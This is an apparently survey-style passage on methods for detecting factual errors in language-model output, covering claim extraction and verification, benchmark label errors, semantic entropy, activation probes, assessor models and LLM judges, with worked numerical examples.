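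Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and include the details needed to identify it. The extractor also reads neighbouring sentences so it can resolve pronouns as it writes each claim. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. Three annotators each judged the same 50 claims against search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them. A small fine-tuned model reached an F₁ of 0.84 against the human labels.

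A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. To reduce the cost of these checks, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a model with 770 million parameters to do only the labelling. For much of the training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences together support a fact. It then wrote versions without one of the sentences, which usually no longer support the fact. To label both versions correctly, a model has to combine the sentences instead of matching words.

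Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck on about 13,000 statements that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by documents. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true acceptance rate and the share of unsupported statements that the assessor rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The Verifiers in TeamBench had a balanced accuracy of 72%.

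ChatGPT's biographies in FActScore had about 35 claims each, of which about 20 were supported and 15 were not. An assessor that was right about 75% of each group would wrongly flag about 5 of the supported claims and pass about 4 of the unsupported ones, so a user could not safely treat the passed claims as verified.

Tang and colleagues also questioned splitting sentences into claims before labelling them. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. One reason may be that a sentence passes only if all its claims pass. If an assessor accepts each of four true claims 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it accepts the whole sentence only 66% of the time. Splitting can still help a search engine find evidence, and it shows the user which part of a sentence is wrong.

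### Methods in 2026

VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination in long answers, uses it as the main measure of factuality, run with GPT-5. Newer research has focused on when and how to split text into claims.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to break sentences into claims. They wanted each claim to be one that an assessor can check, follow from the original sentence, and make sense alone. Together, the claims should cover every checkable fact, each at the level of detail that the labelling model handles best. Nobody can specify that level in advance, so the model learned it from results.

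The model first imitated claims written by a much larger Llama model. It then wrote several sets of claims for each sentence and received a reward for each set. The reward combined correct formatting, another model's marks on a quality checklist, and the accuracy of the final verdict. In one version, the accuracy part was

1 − (p − ℓ)²

where p is the labelling model's combined probability that the sentence is supported, and ℓ is 1 if it really is and 0 if it isn't. A set of claims that led to p = 0.9 for an unsupported sentence would earn only 0.19. The checklist is a useful safeguard, since a set of claims could lead to the right verdict while misstating the sentence.

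Across six test settings, the model trained to split texts into claims reached a macro F₁ of 71.75%. Macro F₁ is the average of the F₁ scores for supported and unsupported items. Without this training, the same Llama model scored 69.76% with VeriScore's instructions and 65.51% with FActScore's, so training added only about 2 percentage points over the better of the two prompts. The trained model produced about 8 claims per text, as did the untrained model with VeriScore's instructions, compared with 23 under FActScore's.

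*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only if it is complicated. The assessor finds the entities in the sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects by a checkable fact. If the links form one compact network, the assessor checks the sentence as a whole. If the network is spread out or falls into separate pieces, the assessor checks each linked pair with the full sentence in view. It then rewrites any unresolved pairs as new claims and searches again for evidence on them.

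The second search had a large effect. The table shows how the verdicts compared with human labels on sentences from long answers. The first two rows leave out the step that selects complicated sentences, so every sentence went through the pair-by-pair check:

| Version | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one search | 94.5% | 83.9% | 55.3% |
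| GPT-4o-mini, second search for unresolved pairs | 88.9% | 48.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, complete system | 86.5% | 44.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.1, complete system | 67.0% | 20.2% | 73.4% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 have similar balanced accuracy in the complete system but make different mistakes. GPT-5.1 accepts less than half as many unsupported sentences as GPT-4o-mini, but it rejects a third of the supported ones. A newsroom might prefer GPT-5.1, but a search tool that used it and hid every rejected sentence would lose a lot of good material.

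In the single-search version, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy fell from 55.3% to 53.9% when it received 20 search results instead of 10, and to 51.1% when it received passages from the full text of web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra text was mostly noise. Searching again with a new query about the unresolved point helped more than adding results from the original query.

With GPT-4o-mini on three test sets, the average balanced accuracy was 53.5% for SAFE, 64.5% for VeriScore and 64.8% for ElementCheck. The scoring rule puts SAFE at a disadvantage, because SAFE produces many fragments and one rejected fragment is enough to reject a whole sentence. The averages also cover different sentences, since each method returned verdicts on only some of them. On 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore judged, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, a difference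 that was not statistically significant. ElementCheck did better when the unsupported sentences also had to be sorted into contradicted and unverifiable, scoring 57.1% against VeriScore's 51.8%.

### When splitting changes the meaning

A language model could introduce errors when it extracts claims from an answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two researchers manually checked 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. One claim contained a factual error that was not in the original answer, and 13 did not make sense without their context. The extractor had also missed 3 claims.

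By this count, extraction is reliable, but the material was fairly easy because the answers listed facts about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. There were also 13 unclear claims in 15 answers, nearly one per answer.

One such claim can hide an error. If the extractor leaves Britain out of the calendar answer's mistake and writes "The switch to the Gregorian calendar skipped ten days", a search will find good evidence for it, because the first countries to switch went from 4 October to 15 October 1582. The assessor would then mark a false statement about Britain as supported, even though every step after the extraction worked correctly.

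An extractor can also correct an error without anyone noticing. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, describes an answer that gives false information about the actor Lanny Flaherty's birth. If the extractor writes the correct date, 18 December 1949, the claim passes and the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Huang proposes measuring whether each claim follows from the original text, whether the claims together cover that text, and whether they repeat one another. The first measure would catch the correction, because the original answer does not support the corrected date.

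A harder problem is that a sentence can be false even when every claim extracted from it is true. Consider the sentence "Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1752 because Pope Gregory XIII ordered it". Britain did adopt the calendar in 1752, and Gregory did order its introduction, but he died in 1585 and had no authority over Protestant Britain. The error is in the word "because", which is lost when the extractor separates the two statements. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation does not show that the victory strengthened the reputation.

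Keeping a sentence whole preserves the connection between its parts, but the assessor then needs evidence for that connection, which is scarcer than evidence for the separate parts. Magomere and colleagues try to preserve such connections while keeping evidence easier to find by having their model list causal, temporal and other relationships before it writes the claims.

This kind of check cannot detect omissions, because every claim in an account can be true even when it leaves out the event a reader most needs to know about. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I of England says that she was queen and that she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it.

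Despite these problems, models label small claims more consistently than whole sentences. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o label the same material. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, probably because a sentence can be partly right. Both models could make the same mistake, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the claim labels are more accurate.

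### When the evidence is missing or wrong

Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% (9 claims), and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore combines them with the inconclusive cases under a single "unsupported" label.

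This simplifies the scoring but discards a distinction an orchestrator could use. A contradicted claim needs correcting, while an inconclusive one may need only a better search or an expert. One of the inconclusive claims was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period, and the researchers found no evidence either way when they searched further.

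Some claims cannot be settled by a single page. A sentence about a general's leadership or a country's competitive edge summarises a large body of evidence, but a search engine returns short extracts. Song and colleagues found that the top result supported or contradicted the claim in about 36% of cases, and the tenth did so in 13%. An assessor that treats "unsupported" as "false" will therefore penalise some correct answers about obscure or complex subjects.

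Sources can also be wrong, as the awards for *Kick* show, and they can disagree. Song and colleagues' three annotators judged 50 claims together and found none inconclusive because of conflicting results. That is reassuring for encyclopedic facts, but the sample was small. Min and colleagues advise against using FActScore on debatable questions or with sources that often conflict, because its definition assumes that the source is consistent.

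### When the test labels are wrong

All the accuracy figures above depend on human labels, which can be wrong too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models labelled each example and explained their reasoning. If a model disagreed with the human label and three model judges found no fault in its reasoning, two of the researchers examined the example themselves. They reviewed 344 examples this way:

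- In 117, or 6.7% of the whole collection, the original label was wrong.
- In 159, or 9.1%, the right label was ambiguous.
- In the remaining 68, the model was wrong.

The models were therefore clearly wrong in only a fifth of these disputes. One ambiguous example depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" mean the same football club. Readers who know Manchester United's nickname would accept the statement, but others might not accept it from the document alone.

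Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks. They had already removed statements that looked unverifiable or copied the document closely, and had balanced the labels. Their method also cannot find errors that all four models share with the human annotators, so more wrong labels may remain in the collection.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro F₁ from 76.0% to 86.0%. A later version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, dropped from second place to fifth among nine assessors. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, reaching 88.7% after seeing nine worked examples. Small models did worst on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

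Most of these examples came from the collection that Tang and colleagues had used to test MiniCheck, so wrong labels may explain part of the gap between its 74.7% and a perfect score. They may also explain small differences between methods. A lead of 2 points means little if 7% of the labels are wrong and the errors favour one method.

### Probing an agent's citations

Research agents increasingly write long reports with dozens of citations, and readers rarely have time to open them all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing "evaluation probes" that check the citations automatically. Its *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test system that receives a research question and documents chosen by people. The system rates every passage for relevance, writes a report with citations, and runs the probes on each citation.

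Every probe is a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria. The demonstration probes cover three attributes:

- Faithfulness: whether the source supports the claim.
- Completeness: whether the text conveys the source's full message, so that the agent cannot pick out a convenient half.
- Sufficiency: whether the source is strong enough for the claim that rests on it.

Suppose an agent writes that the British public opposed the new calendar and cites a letter in which one merchant complains about it. The letter is real and relevant, so a loose check for support might pass the claim. A sufficiency probe should reject it, because one complaint doesn't show what the public thought. If the merchant also wrote that his neighbours welcomed the change, a completeness probe should flag the omission. These probes address some of the distortions that a claim-by-claim check misses.

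A probe returns its verdict with a rationale, and the system stores both in an audit trail that links the agent's claims to the evidence. The probes can run while the agent works, to give it immediate feedback, or after it has finished. NIST presents the work as early research and is asking companies which measurement problems they face. The probes have the known biases of model judges and, like any other assessor, need to be tested for accuracy against human labels. Their verdicts also depend on the chosen documents, so an agent that repeats an outdated guideline from the collection will pass.

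## Checks based on consistency, confidence and predicted success

Many real searches find no evidence, as in the example of George II's opinion of the calendar. An assessor without outside evidence can still look for signs of error in the generator's behaviour. It can ask the generator how confident it is, look up how probable the generator's words were, draw several answers and compare them, or examine the numbers inside the network. An assessor model predicts success before the generator answers, using the generator's record on earlier questions.

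All these methods produce a score, which can be judged on ranking and calibration. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A model that gave 99% to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but be badly calibrated, because every answer it scored at 98% would be wrong.

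### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The simplest check is to ask the generator for the probability that its answer is right. This works with any chatbot and takes only a few extra words. Early results were encouraging. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2022 in which models learned to state their uncertainty about mathematics problems, as numbers or in words. It also cites Tian and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was sometimes better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. However, *Entropy-Tree* (2026) cites later work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models systematically overstate their confidence. A stated confidence is itself generated text, so a model can write "95% sure" because it fits the pattern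 of an answer, even when the figure is wrong.

Token probabilities come from the process of writing itself. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

This product penalises longer answers. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 12%, while two tokens at 0.6 each give 36%, even though every token in the longer answer was more probable. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

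A related method, P(True), prompts the model to classify its own answer as true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. Both methods need access to token probabilities, which some providers do not expose.

After averaging the logarithms, the probabilities still depend on wording as well as content. A model may assign nearly all its probability to answers that give 1752 as the year Britain changed its calendar, but divide it among "1752", "In 1752" and "Britain switched in 1752". Each wording then has a lower probability than the fact they all express.

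### Agreement and semantic entropy

A generator should give much the same answer to a repeated question if it has learned the relevant fact, and varying answers if it is guessing. Majority voting uses the agreement among these answers to pick one, while an assessor uses it to estimate how much to trust an answer.

Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. They wanted to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. The method has three steps:

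1. Put the same question to the generator several times, with random sampling switched on. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 judged whether they did.
3. Find the probability p of each group and compute

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the groups and the logarithm is natural. The full version estimates p from token probabilities. A "discrete" version simply uses each group's share of the answers, and it performed about as well.

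Suppose the question is when Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar, and the ten answers split 7, 2 and 1:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1752 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 1751 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1582 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. If every answer were worded differently and the assessor grouped them by exact wording, it would calculate an entropy of 2.30 and miss that seven of them agree.

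Entropy measures how widely the answers spread, which isn't exactly how much support the leading answer has. A 5–5 split has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 in the table, even though each answer has only half the votes. Entropy also gives one score for the whole question, so "1752" and "1582" get the same score in this example.

Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not imply the exact date, so the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

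The 2024 study tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered questions from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and arithmetic word problems, without source text. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations.

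Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that takes these numbers as input. To train one, developers give the model questions with known answers and record its activations and whether it answered correctly. The probe then learns which activation patterns are associated with correct answers.

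Probes take little compute because they need one pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy needs 5 to 10 generated answers. But they require access to the network and labelled examples to learn from. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, do not need correctness labels because they learn to predict whether semantic entropy will be high or low. They should therefore miss the same errors as semantic entropy.

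Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that the better method depends on the model. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one general and two medical question sets. Their correctness probe used only the activations from the question, so it made its prediction without seeing the answer. On the general set, TriviaQA, the AUROC was:

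| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Qwen's semantic entropy was close to zero on a large share of the questions, including some it answered wrongly. Entropy could not separate these wrong answers from the correct ones, but the probe often gave them a higher risk score. The two scores were only moderately correlated in all four models, and a logistic regression that combined them generally outperformed entropy alone.

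The combination helped least on the harder medical set, where the models often answered wrongly and the probe was hard to calibrate. Phillips and colleagues also trained the combination on the same examples as the probe, which makes its results slightly optimistic. They tested only short answers and fairly small models, so larger models may behave differently.

A probe is also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. In the 2024 study, the classifier trained on activations did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. A hospital with thousands of graded questions like those its staff ask could reasonably start with a probe. A probe is less suitable for a general chatbot, whose future questions are less likely to resemble its past ones.

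### Long answers and long tasks

Two biographies can both be accurate and mention different facts, so comparing the full texts is a poor way to check any one statement. Bouchard and colleagues compared methods that score each claim separately. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write biographies and lists of facts on science and geography, and sampled ten more responses to each prompt. A language model then graded the claims against Wikipedia.

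One of the simplest methods worked about as well as any. It checks whether each of the m new answers implies the claim, and averages the results:

confidence in claim s = (1/m) × Σ P(answer j implies s)

If eight of ten new biographies clearly state that someone was born in Leeds and the other two do not mention a birthplace, the claim scores about 0.8. Another method draws a network linking every claim to the answers that imply it, and scores a claim by how central it is. The third adapts the approach from the 2024 study, turning each claim into a question and measuring agreement among new answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, using the best variant of each method:

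| How the assessor scores a claim | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Central in the network of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Agreement on a question about it | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Stated confidence came between the question-based method and the other two. The question-based method did badly partly because atomic claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers do not indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units that contained several facts, which may explain their better results.

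The question-based method also needs more calls to a language model. It took about 176 extra calls for an answer with 25 claims, compared with 11 for the simple method. The simple method could have used even fewer, because five new answers would have worked almost as well as ten.

Removing low-scoring claims made the answers more accurate. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 72% to about 90%. But out of every 100 original claims, this removed about 27 true ones and 23 false ones, so more true claims were lost than false. The scores were poorly calibrated in most cases, so they are better for deciding which claims to examine first than for estimating how likely each one is to be true.

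*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that calibrated confidence at every step of a task does not give a calibrated estimate for the whole task. For example, suppose two agents work through ten-step tasks, and both are calibrated at each step because they report 95% confidence and get 95% of steps right. The first agent's errors are independent, so it completes about 60% of its tasks without error (0.95¹⁰). The second agent gets every step wrong in 5% of its tasks and none wrong in the rest, so it completes 95% without error.

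Lin and colleagues measured calibration at checkpoints along runs of up to 50 steps by four models. Errors at different steps were correlated, so multiplying the step confidences would not give a reliable estimate. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs, when an agent may be about to declare its work finished.

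### Errors that repeat every time

A generator that answers "1751" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero, whether or not that answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not address consistent mistakes, such as common misconceptions learned from training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine sizes of Llama and Qwen models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, resampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

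Tan and colleagues then tested each kind of detector on both kinds of error, using four models and two question sets. These are the average AUROC figures over the eight combinations:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
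| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy dropped from one of the best methods to slightly worse than guessing. This is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed, while correct answers sometimes vary. The drops for the other methods are more informative. Even the probes did worse on these errors, so a repeated error seems to resemble a correct answer inside the network as well as in the output.

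In the method in the table's last row, the assessor feeds the generator's answer to a different language model, applies a probe to that model's activations, and takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In a test of several second models, a larger one from a different family helped most. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that models more readily accept wrong answers from their own family.

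Combining signals from a single model helps less with these errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the token probabilities of all the sampled answers with measures of how much the answers differ in meaning. Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty when the sampled answers repeat the same wrong meaning, but errors the model makes with consistently high probability remain hard to identify.

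### Consistency across related questions

Asking a model a related question may expose an error that repeating the original question would not. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that said a sparrow is a bird and a bird has feet, but also said a sparrow does not have feet. At least one of these answers must be wrong, and recognizing this doesn't require an outside source.

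Their system, ConCoRD, uses three components to find and repair such conflicts. The base model proposes candidate answers to each question, with probabilities. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, estimates the relations between the candidates. A solver then looks for the set of answers that fits both models' estimates best, choosing one answer per question. In the basic version, the solver gives each set a score by multiplying two kinds of factor:

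- For each chosen answer, the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the base model's probability for it.
- For each relation the set violates, 1 − q, where q is the second model's confidence in that relation.

Suppose the base model gives 95% to "a sparrow is a bird" and 60% to "a sparrow does not have feet", and the second model is 80% confident that being a bird implies having feet. The odds are 19 for the bird answer, 1.5 for no feet and 0.67 for feet:

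- Bird, no feet: 19 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 5.7
- Bird, feet: 19 × 0.67 = 12.7

Any combination of answers that denies a sparrow is a bird scores below 0.1, regardless of the answer about feet. The solver therefore keeps the confident answer that a sparrow is a bird and reverses the doubtful answer about feet.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 entities, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. It raised the F₁ of a question-answering model called Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914, and the F₁ of a larger version from 0.855 to 0.931. The share of relevant logical rules that the smaller model's answers obeyed rose from 83.5% to 92.0%. When the researchers replaced the estimated relations with a list of correct ones collected by hand, F₁ was lower, at 0.862 for the smaller model and 0.905 for the larger one. The estimated relations may have included useful ones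 that the list lacked.

These models were small by current standards, and the questions were simple. The method also relies on the base model's more confident answers being the right ones. If the model were 95% sure that a sparrow is a fish, the solver could change correct answers about a sparrow's feet to match. The solver would also leave false answers unchanged if they were consistent with each other.

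### Predicting success from past results

An assessor model uses past results to estimate the probability that a given system will succeed on a given question, so it doesn't need the system's answer. Each training example combines descriptions of a question and a system with the score the system got on that question.

An overall success rate is a poor guide to whether a system will succeed on a particular task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse mainly as roads get more winding, and another as fog gets thicker, while the failures of two others follow no simple pattern. A passenger could use either of the first two safely by checking the route or the weather. The paper argues that people should prefer the more predictable system when all else is equal. An assessor model is separate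 from the system it assesses, so an outside auditor can build one, and a single assessor can cover several systems.

In the 2022 experiment on reformatting data, a small model rejected almost half of GPT-3's failures before GPT-3 ran, which showed that this approach could work for language models. Researchers have since studied what an assessor model should learn to predict, how much testing each new system needs, and whether the predictions hold on unfamiliar tasks.

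Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, studied what to predict. Suppose a program forecasts households' energy use, and a company wants to act on a forecast only if its squared error will be small. It seems obvious to train the assessor model on squared errors. But if the average error is 10 units, one household with an error of 100 has 100 times the squared error of a typical household. Extreme errors are often flukes that no assessor model could foresee, and they can dominate its training. The researchers tried training on a "logistic" error instead,

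L = 2/(1 + e^(−B|error|)) − 1

with B set so that an average error gives 0.5. An error ten times the average gives almost 1, only twice as much. They then converted the predictions back into squared errors.

On twenty prediction problems with tabular data, training assessors on the logistic error and converting their outputs back was a promising way to predict absolute and squared errors. For classification, a logarithmic score worked well as a substitute for other scoring rules. Errors that also recorded whether a prediction was too high or too low carried more information but were not generally better training targets. None of the twenty problems involved a language model, so the results give developers a reason to try different training targets but don't establish how to grade chatbots.

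Training an assessor for a new model normally requires thousands of that model's graded answers. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to reduce that number with a "generic" assessor trained on the results of many earlier models. They tested the new model on a small set of reference questions and recorded which ones it got right. The assessor combined this record with a numerical representation of the text of each new question to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. In one experiment, they trained the assessor on results from OpenAI's models up to GPT-3.5 and used it to predict which questions four versions of GPT-4 would answer correctly.

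Adding reference questions beyond around 100 brought little further benefit, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. On questions similar to the training set, the generic assessor model was only slightly worse than one trained on the new system's full results. On unfamiliar kinds of question, such as arithmetic when the training questions had tested other forms of reasoning, all the methods lost accuracy and none was consistently best. Even assessor models trained on thousands of the new system's own results sometimes did poorly.

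*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* addresses this weakness by rating what each question demands. It introduces 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

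The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and collected the results of 15 language models on them. For each language model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with a Llama model that had 8 billion parameters and learned directly from the text of the questions, and with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words. The table shows AUROC, averaged with more weight on the more accurate language models:

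| Test questions | 19 demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but their accuracy fell less on new ones. They were also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success was about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings existed, training took 4 seconds per language model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

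The averages combine different results for different kinds of language model. When the test moved from familiar tasks to new benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model. The researchers attribute part of the problem to a shortage of very difficult questions. o1 already answered 84% of the set correctly, so an assessor for the much stronger models of 2026 would probably have few failures to learn from unless developers added harder questions.

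## Language models as judges

An assessor can also be another language model, called a judge, that reads the answer and returns a verdict on it. TeamBench's Verifiers and NIST's citation probes are judges. A judge can assess almost anything that fits in its input, but its verdict is also generated text, so the verdict can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer.

### How a model becomes a judge

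Developers can turn an ordinary chatbot model into a judge with a prompt. The prompt contains the question, the answer, usually a rubric, and an instruction to give a verdict such as "correct" or a score from 1 to 5. The model doesn't change, so developers only need to rewrite the prompt to adapt the judge to a new task.

A judge can also be prompted to pick the better of two answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that judges are better suited to such comparisons than to rating one answer on its own. A comparison helps an orchestrator choose between drafts, but it doesn't show that the better draft is fit to release, because both may be wrong.

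Developers can also train a judge on answers whose correctness they know. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes discriminative judges, which return a number, from generative ones, which write a critique. To make a discriminative judge, developers typically add a small output layer to a language model and train it to give correct answers a score p near 1 and wrong answers a score near 0. The usual training penalty is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so a score of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Such a judge is called a "reward model" because its score can serve as the reward when developers train a generator.

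Developers often train a generative judge to imitate critiques from a stronger model, using only the critiques that reach the correct verdict. They can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for verdicts that match known labels.

According to V and colleagues, prompted models often do worse than trained judges on reasoning benchmarks. But discriminative judges tend to work only in the field they were trained in, and any trained judge may learn to rely on features that merely accompany correct answers, such as a confident-looking layout.

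### Answers, steps and whole runs

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15, and a generator has to work out how long the journey takes. It writes that 9:40 to 10:00 is 30 minutes, that 10:00 to 11:15 is 65 minutes, and that the total is 95 minutes. The total is right, but only because the two errors cancel. An outcome judge, which assesses just the final answer, should accept this solution. A process judge, which scores each step, should reject the first step.

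Step scores show where a solution went wrong, so a system can abandon it early or restart from the last good step. Training a judge to score steps requires labelled examples, which are slow to produce by hand. Many developers instead have a model continue from a step several times, and label the step correct if any continuation reaches the known answer. This tests whether the model can still reach the answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is right. In the train example, a continuation that started again and corrected the first mistake would reach 95 minutes, and the false step would be labelled "correct". AutoCV, another method in the survey, first trains an outcome judge and then tracks how its confidence changes with each new step. A sharp drop suggests that the step is flawed.

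An agent's run is harder to judge than a short solution because it may include many commands, failed attempts and repairs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) applied one scoring method to final answers, single steps and whole runs. In the step-level test, an agent proposed several actions at each step and the judge chose one. Increasing the number of proposals from one to nine raised the agent's success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks.

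A judge can also score an unfinished run to estimate the agent's progress. In 500 pairs of successful and failed coding runs, the average rank correlation between the step number and the judge's score was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. A rising score alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed.

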